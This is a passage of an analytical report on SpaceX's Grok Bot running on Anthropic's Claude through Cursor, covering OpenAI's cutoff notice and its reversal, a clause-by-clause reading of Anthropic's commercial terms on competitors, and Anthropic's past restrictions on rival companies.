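IDC thought OpenAI also had a competitive motive. Cursor competes with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and programmers who wanted the most convenient way to use OpenAI's models would have more reason to choose Codex. Both motives could be real, since a company that distrusts a customer loses less by leaving if some of that customer's users then become its direct customers.

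OpenAI's notice immediately cut Cursor off from new OpenAI models, though Cursor could keep the existing ones until the end date. Programmers could still connect Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts and pay OpenAI directly. Grok Bot's users had no such option, because they can't choose the app's model.

According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026), Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Many people on X doubted this. Truell had good reason to choose a measure that made the loss look small, since he was trying to reassure customers and still negotiating with OpenAI.

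The figure could still be accurate but misleading. Cursor's router sends many easy turns to Grok, which would raise Grok's share of traffic even if programmers did not prefer it for hard work. If an OpenAI request cost four times as much as the average request to any other model, 5% of requests would account for 17% of spending. Truell did not explain what he meant by traffic, so the figure is weak evidence of how much programmers would have missed OpenAI.

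### Why Anthropic stayed

Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised that the company would "continue" to add capacity for Claude in Cursor. He said that Cursor had been a trusted partner since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Shah and Kalia noted that Anthropic was a rival of both companies but had a partnership with SpaceX. Brown did not mention that partnership.

IDC suspected that SpaceX's computers had influenced the decision. Its main evidence was that Anthropic had restricted Claude in Windsurf, another coding tool, when OpenAI was about to buy it, but kept supplying Cursor after SpaceX, also a competitor, bought it. State of AI made the same point, writing that cutting Cursor off would mean enforcing terms "against its own landlord".

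The comparison is suggestive, but the two cases differ in other ways. Cursor was a much more valuable customer, and Windsurf's prospective buyer was OpenAI, probably the rival Anthropic least wanted to help. State of AI gave revenue as the other likely reason Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, so Anthropic might have done so even if it had never rented computing capacity from SpaceX.

Brown's promise does show that Anthropic valued Cursor highly, because Anthropic had been short of computing power for months and any capacity it gave to Cursor was unavailable to its own subscribers. But the promise doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted Cursor's revenue or SpaceX's goodwill.

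The two companies also had a common rival in OpenAI. Gergely suggested in May that Musk might be helping Anthropic to hurt OpenAI, which would benefit from any shortage of computing at Anthropic. Musk was then suing OpenAI for $150 billion, but a jury ruled against him later that month because he had filed too late. The rivalry may well have made it easier for Musk to rent Colossus to a company he had recently called evil.

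### The cutoff that did not happen

OpenAI never cut Cursor off. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI extended the 12 November deadline when it arrived. On 2 December, OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement. Cursor thus kept the models it was expected to lose, according to earlier reports, and gained the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters also reported that the agreement would make Astra available to more developers and businesses.

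OpenAI said the agreement placed stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical work by both companies had made it possible. It has not published the details. If the protections make distillation harder, they address the objection OpenAI raised in August, which is some evidence that its stated reason was sincere. A competitive motive is also possible, because OpenAI may also have decided it was losing too much business.

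The reversal weakens IDC's argument about Anthropic. OpenAI chose to supply Musk's coding tool even though it is not known to rent computers from SpaceX and had spent much of the year in court with him. Access to Cursor's customers, with suitable safeguards, was apparently reason enough. Anthropic may have stayed in August for similar reasons.

### Why Claude and not Gemini or Grok

The ties are a good explanation for why Claude was available. SpaceX could already buy Opus 5.5 through Cursor. The computing contract may have discouraged Anthropic from withdrawing Claude after the purchase, and it gave SpaceX more confidence that Anthropic would not do so suddenly.

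But Claude's availability doesn't explain why SpaceX preferred it. SpaceX could have used Grok, which it owns and didn't need a computing contract to secure. Google is an even stronger counterexample, because its relationship with SpaceX is so similar to Anthropic's. It rents SpaceX's computers under a contract that runs until June 2029, and Cursor already offered its Gemini models. If renting SpaceX's computers were enough to make a company Grok Bot's chosen supplier, Musk would have had nearly as much reason to name Gemini. He singled out Claude, though he may have meant to include Gemini among the "other leading APIs".

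Musk also named Midjourney and Suno, neither of which appears to be a major customer of SpaceX's data centres, so a company evidently didn't need a computing contract to be included in Grok Bot.

OpenAI's notice probably affected the choice more directly. In early October, OpenAI was still refusing to give Cursor new models, which left Claude and Gemini as the obvious outside candidates for demanding work. SpaceX had reason to pick Claude if it thought Claude was better, and Musk's praise for Opus 5.5 suggests that he thought so. The explanation from existing ties is therefore most convincing when combined with the view that SpaceX conceded Claude's superiority.

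The ties could also explain the preference if they made Claude cheaper. If Anthropic had offered SpaceX a large discount on Opus 5.5 as part of the computing deal, Claude would have had an advantage over Gemini unrelated to quality. Two large customers of each other might naturally negotiate such a discount, but no public document or report mentions one.

The companies' share-offering documents don't provide evidence linking their existing ties to the choice of Claude. The passage about computing in SpaceX's S-1 describes Anthropic as a customer. SpaceX filed it on 20 May, before it had agreed to buy Cursor and almost three months before Grok Bot's launch, so it could hardly have named Anthropic as the app's supplier. Anthropic submitted a draft S-1 confidentially on 1 June, and AllMind found no public version as of 6 September. Companies usually describe their main suppliers and competitors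 in these documents, so Anthropic's would be a good place to look for its own account of its dependence on SpaceX.

The December agreement may offer a better test. SpaceX can now get OpenAI's newest models for Cursor, and possibly for Grok Bot, while its computing contract with Anthropic continues. If SpaceX moved Grok Bot's hardest work to Astra, that would show the contract had not tied the app to Claude. An early sign of a switch would be SpaceX's FAQ naming a new model in place of Opus 5.5.

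## What Anthropic's terms allow a competitor to do with Claude

Anthropic's standard terms clearly forbid customers from training a competing model on Claude's answers. They are much less clear about whether a competitor may use Claude in its own product, as SpaceX does with Grok Bot. One clause lets customers build Claude into products they sell, but another bans them from using Claude to build a competing product.

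Cursor, whose systems run Grok Bot, probably buys Claude under a negotiated contract that isn't public. The standard terms still matter because such contracts usually start from them and Anthropic has invoked them against a rival before.

### The terms in force

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that use the Claude API. The version in force when Musk made his announcement is dated 17 June 2025. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, an entry in an archive of companies' legal documents, the terms still had that date on 21 October 2026 and had not changed since the archive began tracking them.

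Clause A.1 allows customers to use Claude "to power products and services Customer makes available to its own customers". For example, an accounting app could use Claude to answer its users' questions. The permission is "subject to these Terms", so the restrictions in clause D.4 limit it.

D.4 bans several kinds of conduct, and also attempts at them:

| Words in the clause | Effect |
|---|---|
| "access the Services to build a competing product or service" | Bans using Claude to make a competitor |
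| "including to train competing AI models" | Names model training as one example |
| "or resell the Services" | Bans selling on access to Claude |
| "except as expressly approved by Anthropic" | Lets Anthropic permit some or all of the above |
| "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" | Bans working out how Claude is made, or copying it |
| "support any third party's attempt" | Bans helping anyone else to do these things |

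### What the exception covers

The approval exception comes right after the mention of resale, and it isn't clear how much of the clause it applies to. If "resell" is another example after "including", like "train", the exception probably applies to the whole list, so Anthropic could approve a competing product, a competing model or a resale business. But "resell" could also pair with "access" at the start of the clause. The clause would then contain two separate bans, one on building competitors and one on resale, and the exception would apply only to resale.

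Lawyers often read a limiting phrase as applying only to the words just before it, especially when no comma separates them. That favours the narrow reading, in which Anthropic can approve only resale.

The clause's history favours the broad reading of the exception. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), in force from May of that year, already had the exception but did not mention resale. The exception came directly after the words about training competing models, so it must have covered at least those. Anthropic's (2024) terms for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using various companies' models, had the same wording in September 2024. Anthropic apparently added "or resell the Services" to the sentence later. It would be strange if a few words added to restrict resale had also removed Anthropic's power to approve anything else.

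Arbitrators and courts sometimes interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. Anthropic's terms rule this out by treating neither party as the drafter. Under the terms, "including" also doesn't limit what comes before it, so the ban on building a competitor isn't limited to training and resale.

Anthropic and SpaceX can change any clause in a document they both sign, so the ambiguity would matter mainly if Anthropic had approved Grok Bot only informally, say in an email from a sales manager. On the broad reading, the email might count as express approval. On the narrow reading, the exception would not apply to a competing product, and SpaceX would need a signed amendment.

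### Whether Grok Bot competes with Anthropic's products

Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, and an agent for general office work, Claude Cowork. According to Anthropic's guide to its legal documents, the same commercial terms apply when a business uses either one through the API or a company plan.

Grok Bot and Claude Cowork are competitors in the ordinary sense, since a firm that wants an agent to prepare its weekly expenses could buy either and would hardly need both. Grok Bot competes less directly with Claude Code, because it passes larger coding jobs to Cursor's agents. But Cursor competes with Claude Code, and SpaceXAI wants to beat Anthropic in that market. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) described the company's own coding agent as an attempt to catch up with Claude.

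ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products*, which says it is not a legal determination, points out that the terms do not define "competing product or service". If the phrase covered every product that overlaps with one of Anthropic's, the permission in A.1 would be of little use. Anthropic sells a chatbot, a coding agent and an office agent, so a large share of the software companies that might want to use Claude would count as competitors. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor after it launched Claude Code in early 2025, so either it does not consider every overlap a breach or it gave Cursor permission.

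SpaceX could also point out that the two clauses use different verbs. A.1 lets a customer use Claude to "power" a product, while D.4 bars the customer from using Claude to "build" a competing one. Claude powers Grok Bot when it sorts a worker's receipts, whereas SpaceXAI's engineers would be using Claude to build Grok Bot if they asked it to write the app's code. On this reading, SpaceX may run the app on Claude even if the app competes with Cowork.

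Anthropic could reply that people commonly describe an app as "built on" the model it mainly relies on. It could add that A.1 is subject to D.4, so permission to power products can't override a ban on competing ones. SpaceX's reading makes better sense of the two clauses together, but not by enough for a company to safely base a major product on it without asking Anthropic.

### Four ways a competitor might use Claude

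Showing Claude's answers to Grok Bot's users is close to what A.1 permits. Under the standard terms, the customer owns Claude's outputs and may share them. The customer must warn users to check factual claims. The Commercial Terms don't require it to name Claude, so SpaceX would not break them by hiding which model answered. The remaining doubt is whether Grok Bot is a competing product. Anthropic's approval would remove that doubt, and Anthropic could attach conditions, such as a ban on using Claude for certain customers or tasks.

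Reselling access means selling Claude itself, or something close to it. Grok Bot's customers can't choose Claude or send it their own API requests, so the app doesn't look much like resale. The Cursor coding tool looks more like resale, because a programmer can pick Opus 5.5 from a list and pay Anthropic's list price for it. Resale with Anthropic's approval is a normal part of its business. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude through their cloud services, as Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* explain, and Carahsoft resells it to US government agencies. SpaceX would clearly break the standard terms if it sold API access to Claude under its own name without approval.

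Training Grok on Claude's outputs would be the clearest breach, because D.4 specifically prohibits training competing models and Grok is one. Owning the outputs wouldn't permit this, because a customer owns them only if it complies with the terms. Anthropic makes an exception for customers who customise a model through its fine-tuning service, but only for use within that service. SpaceX would need explicit permission to train Grok on Claude's outputs, and Anthropic would have little reason to give it.

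But suppose Expense Manager sorts 500 receipts for a firm with Claude's help, and Cursor stores the results. The firm can use them in its accounts. If SpaceXAI later added them to Grok's training data, it might argue that it had accessed Claude to serve the firm and only afterwards found a second use for the results. The clause is about the purpose of the access, so this argument has some basis. It would be hard to maintain if SpaceXAI did this routinely. Customers who use Privacy Mode also have a separate promise that nobody will train on their data.

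A router is a harder case. Cursor trained its router's predictor on real coding sessions, including some in which Claude answered. The predictor only estimates whether a user will be satisfied, so it can't do Claude's work. That makes it hard to describe as a competing model, but it does help decide how much work Claude gets.

The last use is by SpaceXAI's own staff. D.4 restricts what customers do with Claude but doesn't ban competitors from being customers. An accountant at SpaceXAI who asked Claude to check an invoice would not be building a rival product, but an engineer who used Claude to write training code for Grok probably would be, even if none of Claude's text entered Grok's training data.

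Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported in April that some xAI staff had been using Claude for coding instead of Grok, according to people familiar with the matter. Approval could cover only some work, for example by letting Cursor's engineers use Claude on the coding tool but not on Grok. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor has made that limit harder to enforce, because the two teams now train models together.

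### How Anthropic has treated rivals

Anthropic cut off or restricted three rivals, or companies linked to rivals, before Musk's announcement.

| Who lost access | When | Notice | Reason given | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, a coding tool | June 2025 | Less than a week | Reports that OpenAI was buying it, and a shortage of computing power | Limited supply through other providers, and access with a user's own API key |
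| OpenAI | August 2025 | None reported | Breach of Anthropic's terms | Access for benchmarking and safety tests |
| xAI staff using Cursor | January 2026 | None reported | A policy towards major competitors, according to Cursor | Claude for Cursor's other customers |

Windsurf is the closest precedent for Cursor because both were coding tools that sold access to Claude and attracted a buyer that competed with Anthropic. Days after news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic cut almost all of the capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf for three Claude models. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*. Windsurf's free and trial users lost direct access, and the company offered Google's Gemini at a discount as a substitute.

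Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the main reason for the decision was the reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. "It would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", he said, adding that computing power was scarce and Anthropic wanted to save it for lasting partners. Van Klinken (2025), in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)*, found the decision striking because Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew. OpenAI's purchase later fell through, and Windsurf's paying users had direct access again within weeks.

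Kaplan did not accuse Windsurf of breaking any terms. The notice was shorter than the 30 days Anthropic must give to end its standard agreement without a breach. Windsurf may have had a different contract, or Anthropic may have kept the contract and reduced how much Claude it supplied. In either case, Windsurf's users lost Claude without any dispute over D.4.

On 1 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's API access because OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty calling this "a direct violation of our terms of service". OpenAI replied that companies routinely test each other's models to measure progress and improve safety.

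The two companies were partly describing different activities. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and compared its own models with Claude on coding, creative writing and requests for harmful content. Anthropic said it would still provide access for benchmarking and safety evaluation, so it seems to have objected to OpenAI using Claude to develop products, not to OpenAI comparing models. On that reading, SpaceXAI could test Grok against Claude but could not use Claude to help write Grok.

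The third case involved xAI, SpaceX's own AI business, whose staff found in early January 2026 that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* quoted a memo in which xAI co-founder Tony Wu said Cursor had told xAI that Anthropic was applying a new policy to its main rivals. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding* reported that Wu expected staff to become less productive but thought the loss would push xAI to build its own coding models.

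VentureBeat linked the block to D.4, citing people familiar with the matter who called it enforcement of the commercial terms. But Anthropic's only reported explanation came second-hand, through Cursor and then Wu. Wu's memo shows that xAI's staff were using Claude to write code, but not that they were training models on its answers.

Cursor was the customer in this case, and xAI's staff were its users. Under the standard terms, Cursor could have been in breach too, because D.4 bans helping a third party build a competitor. Anthropic blocked xAI's staff and continued to supply Cursor's other users. It might likewise block only Grok Bot if it wanted to keep Cursor's business, provided that it or Cursor could tell Grok Bot's requests from the coding tool's.

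In June 2026, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* repeated an allegation from The Information that xAI had trained models on Claude's outputs and had continued after losing access in January. The article includes no reply from xAI. It notes that Musk had earlier admitted in court that xAI "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and had called this industry standard. That admission doesn't prove the allegation about Claude. If the allegation is true, xAI's conduct falls under the clearest part of D.4.

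Kaplan's reasoning in 2025 would have led Anthropic to stop supplying Cursor once SpaceX owned it. Anthropic instead promised Cursor more capacity. By then, SpaceX was providing some of the computing power that had been so scarce. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reported in November that the computing agreements between the two companies were worth up to $120.5 billion, according to Anthropic's filings. Because Anthropic's circumstances have changed, its past treatment of rivals is a poor guide to what it would do about Grok Bot.

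### Why the standard terms may not decide the matter

Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, and Cursor probably did too. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor had special terms for a change of owner, which suggests that Cursor doesn't simply accept its suppliers' standard terms. Cursor also tells customers in Privacy Mode that model companies keep none of their data after processing it. Anthropic describes zero data retention as a modified commitment for some customers, so Cursor must have at least one arrangement with Anthropic beyond the basic terms.

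Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for Carahsoft's government customers contain an identical D.4 but differ elsewhere. They let Anthropic end a customer's use immediately, on notice, for a breach of the terms, whereas ordinary customers get 30 days to correct one. They also include a promise that the overall security of the service will not materially decrease. Cursor's contract could similarly keep D.4 and change the consequences of breaking it, or add a list of approved products.

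Even if Cursor's contract allows everything Cursor does, it may not cover the rest of SpaceX. The standard terms permit the company that accepts them to use Claude, but don't extend that permission to other companies in the same group. They also forbid a customer to transfer its contract without Anthropic's consent. Because SpaceX kept Cursor as a separate subsidiary, Cursor could probably remain Anthropic's customer without a transfer. Grok Bot's requests pass through Cursor's servers, so SpaceX can argue that Cursor is the company using Claude. That argument would be weaker if SpaceXAI controlled the requests or bought the tokens itself.

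Anthropic has publicly supported supplying Claude to Cursor under its new owner. Tom Brown promised extra capacity two weeks after the purchase closed and 17 days after Grok Bot launched, so Anthropic knew who owned Cursor and could easily have known that Cursor's systems also ran Grok Bot. But Brown mentioned only Claude in Cursor. His promise is good evidence that Anthropic accepted the sale of Claude to a SpaceX company, and much weaker evidence that it approved Grok Bot.

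After the announcement, Anthropic could have given 30 days' notice under the standard terms on 7 October and ended the supply on 6 November. SpaceX's documentation still named Opus 5.5 on 12 November, so Anthropic evidently did not respond immediately by ending the agreement on standard notice. It may have complained privately or been bound to a longer notice period.

D.4 of the standard terms requires express approval, so Anthropic's silence isn't permission. Another clause preserves Anthropic's rights even if it delays using them. If SpaceX had no approval, Anthropic could tolerate Grok Bot for a year and then object.

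Anthropic has probably agreed to Grok Bot's use of Claude in some form. Musk announced it publicly and named the model, and a company secretly breaching a supplier's contract would be unlikely to advertise it. SpaceX also had a strong reason to avoid a dispute, because Cursor could have lost access to Claude just when OpenAI was preparing to leave. But this is an inference from the companies' behaviour, and a private agreement could contain limits that Musk didn't mention in his short post.

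### What Anthropic could do if it objected

Anthropic's fastest response under the standard terms is to suspend all or part of a customer's access, which it can do if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking D.4. Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but there is no minimum waiting period, and it isn't liable for the business the customer loses. It must restore access as soon as reasonably possible once the customer has fixed the problem. SpaceX could fix a problem with Grok Bot by sending the app's requests to other models.

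Anthropic can also end the agreement without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice. Ending it for a serious breach takes 30 days too, and the customer can prevent this by correcting the breach in that time. If Anthropic simply wanted to leave, it would therefore gain little by accusing SpaceX of a breach, since it would wait just as long and might have to prove the breach.

SpaceX would struggle to get a ruling before its users lost Claude. The terms require the companies to spend 45 days trying to settle a dispute informally before either can go to arbitration. For a US customer, a single arbitrator in San Francisco would then decide the case under California law. Arbitration is usually private, so the public might never learn how the arbitrator interpreted D.4.

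Damages would be a weak remedy for Anthropic, because the terms exclude compensation for lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If Cursor had paid $3 billion in that time, Anthropic could recover no more than $3 billion, even if Grok Bot had taken far more business from Claude Cowork. Anthropic could still ask a court to order SpaceX to stop. Such an order would be most useful in a dispute over training, because cutting off access doesn't prevent a competitor from training on answers it has already collected.

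Buying Claude through Amazon would not have protected SpaceX under the 2024 Bedrock terms. They contained the same ban on building competing products, and they let Anthropic require Amazon to suspend a customer.

Renegotiation is more likely than any of these because the two companies do so much business with each other. Anthropic could ask for a higher price, a limit on how much Grok Bot uses Claude, or the right to inspect how Cursor stores Claude's answers. The standard terms already require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information that support compliance with Anthropic's usage policy. SpaceX has shown that it will accept such conditions from a supplier. Its December agreement with OpenAI added protections for the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs.

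Anthropic's service terms also let it put pressure on SpaceX by designating Opus 5.5 as a "covered" model. Anthropic could then keep the model's prompts and answers for safety reviews, even if it had promised a customer zero retention. SpaceX would have to change its promises to Privacy Mode customers or stop using the model for their work.

### What Grok Bot's users would notice

Many users would probably notice little if Claude disappeared from Grok Bot, because Cursor's servers could send the same requests to Grok, Gemini or perhaps one of OpenAI's models. The weekly expenses summary might be written in a different style, or contain more mistakes if the replacement was worse at long jobs.

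A sudden suspension would be more disruptive than one with a month's notice. Tasks in progress could stop or fail, and overnight routines might be unfinished in the morning. SpaceX could reduce the damage by switching automatically to a backup model, but that model would have to continue Claude's unfinished work from a record of it. The worker would do well to check that week's summary carefully, especially any claims the Bot had only partly processed.

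Programmers would see the change sooner. Those who had made Claude the default for Cursor's Cloud Agents would have to pick another model, or Cursor might pick one for them. When Windsurf's users lost direct access to Claude, they could still connect their own Anthropic accounts. Grok Bot has no such option, so users who wanted an agent that ran on Claude would have to switch to another product, such as Claude Cowork.
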